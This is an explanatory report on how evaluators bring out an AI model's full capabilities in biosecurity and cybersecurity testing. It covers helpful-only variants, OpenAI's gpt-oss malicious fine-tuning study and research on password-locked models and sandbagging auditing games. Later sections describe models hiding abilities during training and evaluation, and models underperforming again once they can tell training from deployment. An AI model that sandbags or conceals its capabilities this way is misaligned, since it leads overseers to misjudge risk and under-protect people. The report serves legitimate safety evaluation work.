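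The "Critical" threshold concerns whether a model can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or can complete the whole process without people. OpenAI also ran these tests on a helpful-only version of the model. The table shows the results of three new tests.

| Prediction task | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
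| Which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The two versions scored about the same, and the helpful-only one did slightly worse on the first task, so refusals did not keep the scores from reaching the thresholds. In the first task, the model received measurements for about half the mutations before predicting the rest. It could learn from these examples during the test without any change to its weights, which supports the view that good prompting can achieve some of what training does. It is unknown how much more training on the task would have raised the scores.

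In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A higher score after task training could not have changed that classification.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card (2026)* on an exercise with two experts in pandemic science. The experts questioned a "railfree" (helpful-only) model to see whether it would reveal sensitive information about biological threats. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might at first. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is useful evidence about beginners, but a determined specialist would prompt the model much harder.

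Anthropic also uses helpful-only versions, including in its biology tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (2026)*, based on evidence up to 3 June, credits the company with "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming. This doesn't show whether Anthropic trained the models on the tested tasks. The institute's 2025 comparison listed no helpful-only version for Google DeepMind, but that is weak evidence about what Google does now.

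### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, all built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. One had the biology classifiers switched off but kept whatever refusals OpenAI had trained into the model. A "railfree" variant had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals, and others had the full safeguards of the public product.

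The variants differed most on a test of whether an agent can evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. With full safeguards, the model refused every request. The railfree variant refused none and scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. The first variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models in the same configuration had refused all of them. In some cases this variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio considered risky because the help could also apply to harmful sequences. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

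An evaluator who had seen only the public product would have missed both the model's skill and the fact that classifiers were, for a time, almost its only protection. On the Virology Capabilities Test, four variants scored between about 59% and 62% when SecureBio excluded refused questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Safeguards affected how often the model answered much more than how well it answered. None of the comparisons included a variant trained on the tasks, so they measure what the safeguards held back but not what training would add.

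SecureBio's schedule illustrates why outside evaluators might test a model without training it on the task. SecureBio received access on 26 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. It had 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU code suggests for most evaluations. Building a set of practice tasks, training on it and repeating the work for the updated model would have been difficult in that time. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose which configurations it could test and to state publicly if its access was insufficient.

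### When the weights are released or stolen

The case for stopping at a helpful-only model is weakest when somebody else has the weights, because that person can train the model freely. Using one version for many tests is convenient for the tester, but that doesn't matter to an attacker, who may want only one skill. The cost of training still deters some people, but after an open release one well-funded group can train the model and share the result with everyone. There is also less reason to worry that training on the task inflates scores, since whoever holds the weights could teach the model the same skill.

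A developer could try to allow for this with a safety margin, releasing the weights only if the helpful-only score is well below the threshold. In the magic tricks example, a margin of more than ten questions would have been enough. But to find that out, the developer would have to train the model, or else assume that it responds to training as an earlier model did.

OpenAI makes theft of GPT-6 Astra less likely by encrypting its checkpoints and limiting access to them. If a thief wanted the model for cyberattacks, training it on those tasks before testing would have added little to OpenAI's assessment, which already put the model at the highest level. In biology, the model stayed below all four of the current Critical thresholds, but OpenAI reported no task training. How much closer a thief could bring it to those thresholds depends on what training adds once the refusals are gone, which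 OpenAI studied directly in gpt-oss.

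## How much training added in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The same day, it published a study by Wallace and colleagues that estimated how dangerous the larger model could become if an attacker trained it further. They applied malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the resulting models with the released version and with other models.

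Scores in biology rose, mainly because the training removed refusals and the model could use a web browser. Scores in cybersecurity barely changed. OpenAI concluded that neither trained version reached its High threshold. These results are for 2025 models, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached Critical in cybersecurity, so they are a poor guide to what a current model could do after similar training.

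Wallace and colleagues changed the study's abstract when it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. They had written in the 2025 version that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but they replaced this with a statement that the results had led them to believe the release would do limited "net new harm".

### The assumed attacker

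The study assumes an attacker with technical skill, good software for further training finished models, the ability to collect data on the harmful task, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips. An organisation that could train such a model itself would gain less from the release.

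The assumed attacker has more money than the thieves in the EU code's glossary. OpenAI's team was even better equipped than that attacker, because it used the RL system behind the company's o-series reasoning models. If that team could not raise a score much, an attacker who tried the same approach with worse tools probably couldn't either.

The study does not cover actors with greater resources, who might do better. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the retraining.

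OpenAI trained only the larger of the two models, and did not train it for AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, which concerns models that speed up AI research. OpenAI expected more practice to add little because gpt-oss had already practised many software and research tasks during its ordinary training. It tested the released version and one without refusals, and both clearly lacked the abilities required for the High level. The expectation is reasonable, but OpenAI did not train a third version to check it.

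### Two kinds of training and two comparisons

OpenAI gave gpt-oss an extra round of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which produced a helpful-only version. OpenAI also trained the model on tasks, again mostly with RL. It chose RL because RL can add skills while preserving the way the model reasons.

OpenAI trained one version of the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, including data from human experts and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The model used a web browser during this training. OpenAI trained another version for cybersecurity on capture-the-flag challenges, which the model attempted with a command line and a browser. OpenAI did not release either version.

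OpenAI also scored a version of gpt-oss that had its refusals removed but received no task training. Its score corresponds to the helpful-only score of 45 in the magic tricks example, and readers can use it to tell how much of a gain came from compliance alone.

The main closed model in the comparison was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The open-weight models compared with gpt-oss were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The team began with R1-0528 and added the other two when they came out during the study.

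Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps to judge absolute risk, the risk that exists once a model is available, regardless of what other models already allow. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in both domains, so a trained gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 should also be below High. Comparing gpt-oss with the open-weight rivals helps to judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and tools. A new release adds little marginal risk if attackers can already download an equally capable model.

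### Results in biology

OpenAI reported results on four biology tests that had human expert scores for comparison. It wrote two of them with Gryphon Scientific, a company that specialised in dangerous biological agents.

| Test | Task | Human score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused |
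| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on things that people mostly learn through practice | 80% for the experts' consensus, 63% for a strong individual | Every model scored between the two |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published procedures | 54%, with a median of 42% | Every model scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 short-answer questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Every model scored below it |

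The human scores were calculated in different ways. On the tacit knowledge test, the consensus score of 80% uses the answer most experts chose for each question, while 63% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA. The study describes 54% as their 80th-percentile score, but the model card calls it the consensus score. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score among only 12 experts, so it depends heavily on how two or three people did.

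After training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and trailed it on the other three. The model card shows o3 ahead on the tacit knowledge test too. A small change in the set-up could easily reverse a one-point lead, and the study's conclusion does not depend on that lead.

ProtocolQA probably mattered most to the conclusion about High. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If trained gpt-oss had beaten the experts on ProtocolQA, it would have been much harder to defend the claim that it remained less capable than o3.

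The study also used four tests from SecureBio:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a chosen set of pathogens.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test asks people or models to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI used the 101 questions that need no images, because gpt-oss handles only text. Human experts average about 22% on the original test.
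- World-Class Biology has 70 open questions on highly specialised topics.

Trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. But OpenAI had some doubts about the software that connected R1-0528 to the web. If that software was a poor fit for R1-0528, part of gpt-oss's lead over it came from the tools.

SecureBio's wider assessment included biological design problems, agent tasks, and manual questioning. Trained gpt-oss generally did better on it than R1-0528, which had received no such training, but was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. The two OpenAI models' similar scores on knowledge tests therefore did not mean they were equally useful.

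Wallace and colleagues credit most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. The effect of refusals is clearest on the long-form questions. But the model never refused on ProtocolQA, so removing refusals could not have helped there. Browsing helps most when a question depends on an obscure fact that the model can look up.

Practice on biology tasks therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement. An attacker could also get some of the benefit of browsing without training anything, because OpenAI had already taught the released model to use a browser. The study trained it to browse more effectively. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, which may have limited what practice could achieve.

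### Results in cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school competitions, college competitions and a set with no assigned level. Their subjects included cryptography, forensics, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. The team kept the professional-level challenges for testing. It ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12.

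Training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the trained version scored 3 points below o3. OpenAI did not report the trained version's score on the college-level challenges because it had been trained on them. o3 scored highest on those challenges, followed by the released gpt-oss.

The other test consisted of five simulated networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a series of steps to reach a goal. Without hints, every model failed on all five. The study reports some successes with hints, while the model card reports none. The authors thought that a cybersecurity professional could solve all five, so the models fell far short of that level even by the study's account.

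A result of zero still leaves some uncertainty. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so a model could succeed almost one time in ten and still have a small chance of showing nothing. At that rate, its pass@12 would be

1 − (1 − 0.095)¹² ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. Failure on all five networks makes such a high rate unlikely across the board, but a modest rate on one of them would be hard to detect.

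### Why the cybersecurity training added so little

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two main sources of improvement in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and it found useful information only 4% of the time. The team had blocked websites with solutions to the challenges.

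Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures they observed to the model's weak general skill as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the limits on its tools, overlooked hints, abandoned promising approaches, and sometimes gave up and guessed. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that practice on hacking challenges changed little.

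A shortage of useful practice could have had the same effect, because in RL a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. The released model already did well on the high-school challenges, so in many groups there every attempt may have succeeded, and in many groups on the harder challenges every attempt may have failed.

The team's other experiments count somewhat against this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning does not depend on a mixture of successes and failures, yet fine-tuning on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3 brought no clear improvement. However, these examples covered only challenges that the predecessor had solved, none of them at the professional level, so they may not have demonstrated the skills that the test required.

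The team also had the model propose several next actions at each step and choose among them. None of the other methods improved the score by more than four percentage points or raised it to o3's level. This makes it less likely that the weak result came from one badly configured RL run, though all the methods relied on simple tools and limited data.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also run the same model again and again. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores on professional challenges, using a modified version of the usual formula:

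pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent and this is the ordinary formula. If α is lower, extra attempts help less, as when a model keeps making the same mistake. For example, if α is 0.5, 100 attempts give the same chance of success as 10 independent ones, since the square root of 100 is 10.

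The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. The study also mentions 50% as a professional human level, and the same formula gives an upper limit on the number of attempts needed for that:

1. At 75%, the chance that all attempts fail is 0.25, so (1 − p)^(367^α) = 0.25.
2. At 50%, the chance that all attempts fail is 0.5. This is the square root of 0.25, so k^α must be half of 367^α.
3. Therefore k = 367 × (1/2)^(1/α).

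k is about 184 if the attempts are independent and about 92 if α is 0.5. An attacker who would accept 50% therefore needs at most half as many attempts as one who wants 75%, and less than half as many if the attempts resemble one another.

These figures are extrapolations from a formula that assumes the model would eventually solve every challenge, so the predicted score always approaches 100% as k grows. That assumption may not hold, because if the model has no chance on 30% of the challenges, its score can never exceed 70%. But an attacker who improves the tools between attempts might need far fewer than 367.

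### How well the conclusions hold up

Wallace and colleagues did not give the open-weight rivals the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss because they lacked the capacity to repeat it on each one. They used special prompts to get past the rivals' refusals and, for most of the tests, ran them without browsing. They point out that these differences tend to favour gpt-oss, so they are confident that a rival with a higher score really is more capable.

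Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 60 after training and a rival model scores 58 without it. Releasing gpt-oss then appears to raise the best available score by 2 points. But if the same training would raise the rival to 64, attackers already had a better option, and the release adds nothing to the best available score. Training only gpt-oss therefore makes the marginal risk of releasing it look larger than it is, which strengthens the conclusion that the release changed little.

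The conclusion is weaker if gpt-oss is easier to use than its rivals. The authors say their scores don't account for how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, among other factors. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with the same score needs much more equipment, releasing gpt-oss would still give dangerous help to more people.

Marginal risk also depends on when a model is released. When the work began, R1-0528 was the main open-weight rival, and SecureBio found that trained gpt-oss was generally ahead of it. OpenAI later found that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were competitive with trained gpt-oss. gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had released it before those two models.

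A developer that considers only marginal risk can miss a gradual build-up. Suppose ten releases each raise the best open-weight score on some test by 3 points. Each developer could accurately report a small change, but the best score would have risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

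The comparison with o3 indicates absolute risk only as well as the tests do. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in a real attack, and a model might do better or worse on the real steps. In biology, o3 was also fairly close to OpenAI's High capability threshold, so scoring slightly below o3 provides only limited reassurance.

The "worst case" in the study's title is the worst that one well-equipped team found with the methods it tried, so the study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. The training dataset was small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. For example, cryptography challenges were well represented, but previously unknown flaws in real software were absent. The scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved performance by letting agents delegate work to subagents. The authors also thought that further pretraining,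 such as restoring the filtered documents, might achieve more than additional RL.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's laboratory test, the margin of error is about 10 points for a score near 50% on the 101 virology questions, and about 12 points for a score near 30% on the 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. These margins overstate the uncertainty when comparing two models on the same questions, because both face the same easy and hard ones. Even so, a lead of 3 to 5 points on one such test is weak evidence that one model is better.

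The authors calculated margins of error for the cybersecurity scores by repeatedly drawing samples from the attempts at each challenge, recalculating pass@12, and taking the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That range contains 90% of the recalculated scores, although the study labels it a 95% interval. It also reflects only chance variation between attempts at the same challenges, so a different set of professional challenges could move the score further.

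This uncertainty matters less for the broad conclusion about cybersecurity, because without hints all the models failed on the simulated networks, and several methods of improving gpt-oss led to roughly the same score on the professional challenges. The results are less suited to ranking trained gpt-oss against a close competitor, or to showing that training added exactly nothing.

### A larger gain from a much smaller budget

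Another 2025 study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, seems to point the other way. Within a budget of 8 hours of computing on an H100, costing under $36, they improved an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40%, from a baseline of 0.58 to more than about 0.81.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as an improvement. Wei and colleagues started from the success rate of a single attempt, so their gain included the benefit of making more attempts. Most of that gain came from repeated attempts and prompt changes rather than training. OpenAI reported pass@12 before and after training, so its starting score already included the benefit of repeated attempts.

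The choice of measure can also hide a real effect of training. Suppose a model solves each challenge in a set 20% of the time, and training raises this to 30%. Its single-attempt score has improved by half. Its pass@12, however, goes from

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93% to 1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 99%

which is a rise of only about 6 points. The gpt-oss result is consistent with some improvement in reliability on challenges that the model could already solve within 12 attempts. It is stronger evidence that training did not bring many new challenges within reach.

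The two studies also used different models and challenges. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older coding model, on challenges from a high-school competition. OpenAI started from a model already trained extensively as an agent and used professional challenges to test the effect of further training. It had stopped reporting high-school challenges in its model card because they were too easy to reveal much about risk. When an older model attempts easier challenges, more of its failures can be fixed by a second attempt or a better prompt.

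The two results are compatible because a small budget can substantially improve a weak agent on easy tasks, while a large one may add little if the model is already well trained and the remaining tasks are hard. To compare training's effect directly, researchers would need to test both models on the same challenges and report single-attempt and repeated-attempt scores before and after training.

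## Whether a trained model can still score below its real ability

OpenAI's training barely raised gpt-oss's score on professional hacking challenges. The model may already have been near its limit, or the training may have failed to bring out what it could do. Developers who wrongly assume the model was near its limit could release one that is more dangerous than they realize.

### Why training can miss an ability

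RL reinforces only what a model tries, so it misses any method the model never tries, even if the model could carry it out well. This may be unintentional, for example if the model habitually starts every task the same way. But Hubinger (2023) warned in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that a model could also deliberately hide an ability by never using it during training, a problem known as exploration hacking.

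Evaluators can respond by first training the model on some human examples, so that good attempts start to appear. But Hubinger noted that evaluators usually choose RL for tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. He suggested starting from weak examples and using RL to improve on them. Redwood Research proposes that people point out an approach the model is neglecting and check whether it follows the suggestion. This helps only with approaches that people can think of.

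RL also depends on graders who recognise good work. Suppose a model has two ways of working out how a magic trick was done. The ordinary way gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the grader recognises every right answer. The unusual way is right 90% of the time, but its explanations are so strange that the grader accepts only half of the correct ones. The average rewards are

ordinary: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60
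unusual: 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45

RL will therefore favour the ordinary way, and the trained model will score about 60% when it could have scored 90%.

Supervised fine-tuning needs no grader, but imitating people can make a model perform worse if its own methods are better. The training can also damage the model. In experiments described in *Supervised fine-tuning as a method for training-based AI*, fine-tuning stopped a model from giving deliberately wrong answers to maths problems, but the model recovered only 50–90% of its normal performance. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* raises the possibility that future models will reason in ways that are hard to imitate, which would rule out ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

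A model can also score below its ability when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half. The model's score on it may then stay low, and the developer would see no sign of this in the training results. This is much less likely with a larger collection of similar questions. If a model underperforms on 20 questions out of 200, the chance that all 20 are in the test half is less than one in a million. But developers rarely have that many expert questions, and they may deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks.

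Some skills may be impossible to train directly. For example, a model that has learned how to learn from experience over days might be able to do the same over a month-long project. If training on month-long tasks doesn't work, developers can't use it to find out whether the model is underperforming on them.

Hubinger trusted supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more than RL, provided that evaluators draw the training and test questions at random from the same collection. SFT doesn't rely on the model's own attempts, so the model can't undermine training by withholding them. It could keep its score down only by interfering with how training changes its weights, which he thought would be too difficult until models were well beyond human ability. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* also argues that this would be hard for current models. Redwood Research is more concerned about ordinary failures,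 such as having too few examples.

Carlsmith's *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023) takes the most optimistic position. It holds that if a model is capable of a task and people can check the result, existing training methods can almost always get the model to do it, unless the model is wildly superhuman. The magic grader does not contradict this, because it cannot check the unusual answers. A method that the model never tries is a more direct challenge, because checking works but the model never produces an attempt to check.

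### Safety margins

Even a successful training run measures only what current methods can bring out, and attackers may later have better ones. METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all that work in advance. The evaluator gives the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, together with the best available scaffold. It then improves the model's performance on a development set of tasks, and finally runs a separate test set. METR divides the failures into three kinds:

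- Spurious failures have an easy fix and say little about ability. Examples are an ethical refusal and a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator must correct these even on the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development set but lets those on the final test stand.
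- Trade-offs have a fix that would cause trouble on other tasks. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of its allowance of tokens. The evaluator can correct such failures on the final test, or work on them beforehand and let the rest stand.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 test runs, and 12 of the 70 failures turn out to be spurious. Counting those 12 as successes raises the score from 30% to 42%. This may be slightly too high, since the model might have failed some of the 12 anyway for another reason, but in a safety test it is less dangerous to overestimate a model's ability than to underestimate it.

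At the end, the evaluator declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that its safety margin, the allowance for what further elicitation might add, is sufficient. METR recommended checking these declarations later, for example by asking a second team to try to improve the model's performance. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

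In an accompanying evaluation protocol, METR (2024) proposed adding the margin before comparing a model's score with any threshold. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one below. Adding up the model's success rates at all the levels gives a number L, which converts to a task length:

H = 4^L minutes

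In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, so L is 3.34 and H is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. If the developer expects better elicitation to add 0.1 to the success rate at three of the levels, L rises to 3.64 and H to about 155 minutes, or 2.6 hours. H would then exceed a two-hour threshold only if the developer included this margin.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. To estimate it roughly, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 agentic tasks. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5% of them. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but this last gain was not statistically significant.

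The scores of 30% and 38% each have a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be

√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5

so the true gain could be anything from about zero to about 16 points. This is only a rough guide, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Still, a developer that used this experiment to set a safety margin would do better to allow 16 points than the 8 that METR observed.

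METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. The gpt-oss results in cybersecurity fit this conclusion. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which at the time offered only supervised training, and METR's tasks did not focus on dangerous skills. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Because METR's figures come from models released in 2023, they are more useful as an example of how to measure a margin than as a guide to how large one should be today.

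A margin measured this way allows for tools and training the evaluator has not yet tried. It offers much less protection against a model that sandbags, because the hidden ability could be any size.

### Password-locked models

To find out whether training recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know. Few natural examples exist, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made their own. They trained models to perform well when a password was in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it was not. They then tried to recover the ability by further training, without using the password. One way to express the result is as a fraction:

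share recovered = (score after training − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 46% after training, then training has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 90%.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers used separate problems for locking the models, training them afterwards and testing them at the end.

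A few good examples were usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, one was often enough. The multiple-choice test needed a few hundred, probably because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a worked solution. In code and maths, the trained models scored nearly as well without the password as with it.

They never did so when explaining mistakes in code. On that task, RL had given the model a hidden skill better than supervised training on the reference explanations could produce. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used explanations from the stronger model itself, the locked model came very close to its full score, but an evaluator of a real model would not have those explanations.

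When trained on examples from Llama 7B, a less capable model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often remained far below their real ability, however many examples they were given. In its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that if the earlier version was worse at the tasks, the results were weaker evidence about Claude 3's limits.

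The recovered ability often carried over between subjects. Training on one group of maths problems unlocked the others, and this largely held even when each group had its own password. On the multiple-choice test, how well the ability carried over depended on the subject. Training worked poorly when it used a subject the researchers had left out of the locking, which supports the concern about training tasks that differ from the test.

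The researchers also tried methods for cases where evaluators can score answers but have no good examples. In each round of expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. In another method, the model learned from pairs of its own answers to the same problem. Both methods recovered most of the model's ability to write code and explain mistakes.

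Reinforcement learning worked less well on maths, because the locked model had been trained to imitate a weak model that rarely produced correct answers. Yet training on a few good examples recovered almost all of the same ability. An evaluator who had used only RL would have seen a low score after training and might have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at maths, even though it did well when given the password.

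A longer run would not necessarily have helped. Over 50 rounds, expert iteration produced 32,000 answers. If a model gives a correct answer only once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of seeing even one in such a run is

1 − 0.99999³²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

RL failed, as the researchers expected, when the locked model produced random text instead of imitating a weak model. Combining RL with training on examples of middling quality often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone.

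### The auditing game

The researchers in the password study knew which models were underperforming, but an evaluator of a new model doesn't. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore set up a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute, with researchers from Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two were password-locked and three performed at their real ability, though the team gave two of those three odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, as decoys. A second team received the models and their test scores and had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

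Both locked models came from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and examine their internal activity. It could train them only in the second phase, for which it had 80 person-hours.

Prompting largely misled the team. It tried examples of the task and 16 other prompts, including some with no obvious reason to help, such as Bible verses. Many of these raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the locked ones. Cedar, which was scoring below its real ability, improved less than some honest models. The team classified only one of the five models correctly and reported that Cedar was the only model it would be confident in deploying.

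Training worked much better, even with a single example. For each test, the team chose one problem the model found difficult and trained the model repeatedly on a correct solution by Claude Opus 4. This raised Cedar's score above its score with the password. In an analysis after the game, the same method raised Oak's score on the capture-the-flag challenges by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training was a large overestimate of how much Oak had been hiding.

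The training also raised some scores of models that were not deliberately scoring low. Baobab, one of these models, gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and a small Llama model that the team knew was not deliberately scoring low gained 10 points on a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning game.

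| Method | Cedar | Oak | Models hiding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8 points on the hacking challenges, enough to raise suspicion | Often gained as much as the locked models |
| One solution from the tested task | Rose above its score with the password | About 35 points | Sometimes gained, by 10 points in two cases |
| One solution from a different task | 17 points on hacking and 41 at tic-tac-toe, after training on science questions | Almost no gain | The small Llama model gained 10 points on reasoning after training on code |
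| Training to remove refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated. The team trained each model in several stages and kept the version that scored best on the test, so luck could add a few points to any model's gain.

A large gain therefore does not show that a model was sandbagging. Either way, the higher score is a better estimate of what the model can do, which helps a developer decide which safeguards it needs. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the tested tasks to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detection as a separate and harder problem.

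Training on the wrong tasks can give false reassurance, as it did with Oak. After the first phase, the team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was underperforming on the hacking challenges. In the second phase, the team ran out of time to train Oak on such challenges, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding problems instead and saw no improvement on hacking. It then lowered its estimate to 45% and wrongly classified Oak as honest. With training included, the team classified two of the five models correctly, up from one before.

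Training the models to give helpful answers to harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but no model did better on the tests and most did worse. This result bears on the argument for testing a helpful-only model, because the other reason for the low scores remained after the refusals had almost disappeared.

Earlier studies had found refusal training more useful. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on password-locked models. The techniques included prompting with examples, refusal training, supervised fine-tuning, and steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Taylor and colleagues add that steering failed on a more robust kind of locked model, while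 fine-tuning could still recover the ability. They suggest that refusal training worked better in earlier studies because it often used material much closer to the tests. Using such material makes refusal training more like task training, and more likely to raise the scores of honest models as well.

The auditing games included only ten models, five of them in a practice round, with one detecting team at a time. The results show that prompting can fail badly and that a single example can succeed, but they do not reliably show how often either happens.

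### When good examples are not available

Claude Opus 4 could supply correct solutions because the tests had clear answers that a stronger model could find. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to write a good example answer for an open-ended task such as research. They also warn that a model with a distinctive way of reasoning could do worse after learning from another model's solutions. In such cases, evaluators may have to rely on RL or weaker examples instead.

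*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) describes tests of supervised fine-tuning and RL on models that the researchers had trained to underperform at competition maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Only weaker models served as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, supervised fine-tuning on its answers recovered nearly all of the lost ability. When it was much weaker, fine-tuning recovered less, but RL afterwards recovered the rest. RL alone almost always taught the models to exploit the weak grading instead of doing better work.

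This is close to Hubinger's suggestion of starting with weak examples. The supervised stage gets the model to stop underperforming, so that RL has good attempts to reward. The method worked only when the models could not distinguish training from later use. Models that could distinguish them could perform well in training and then underperform again afterwards.

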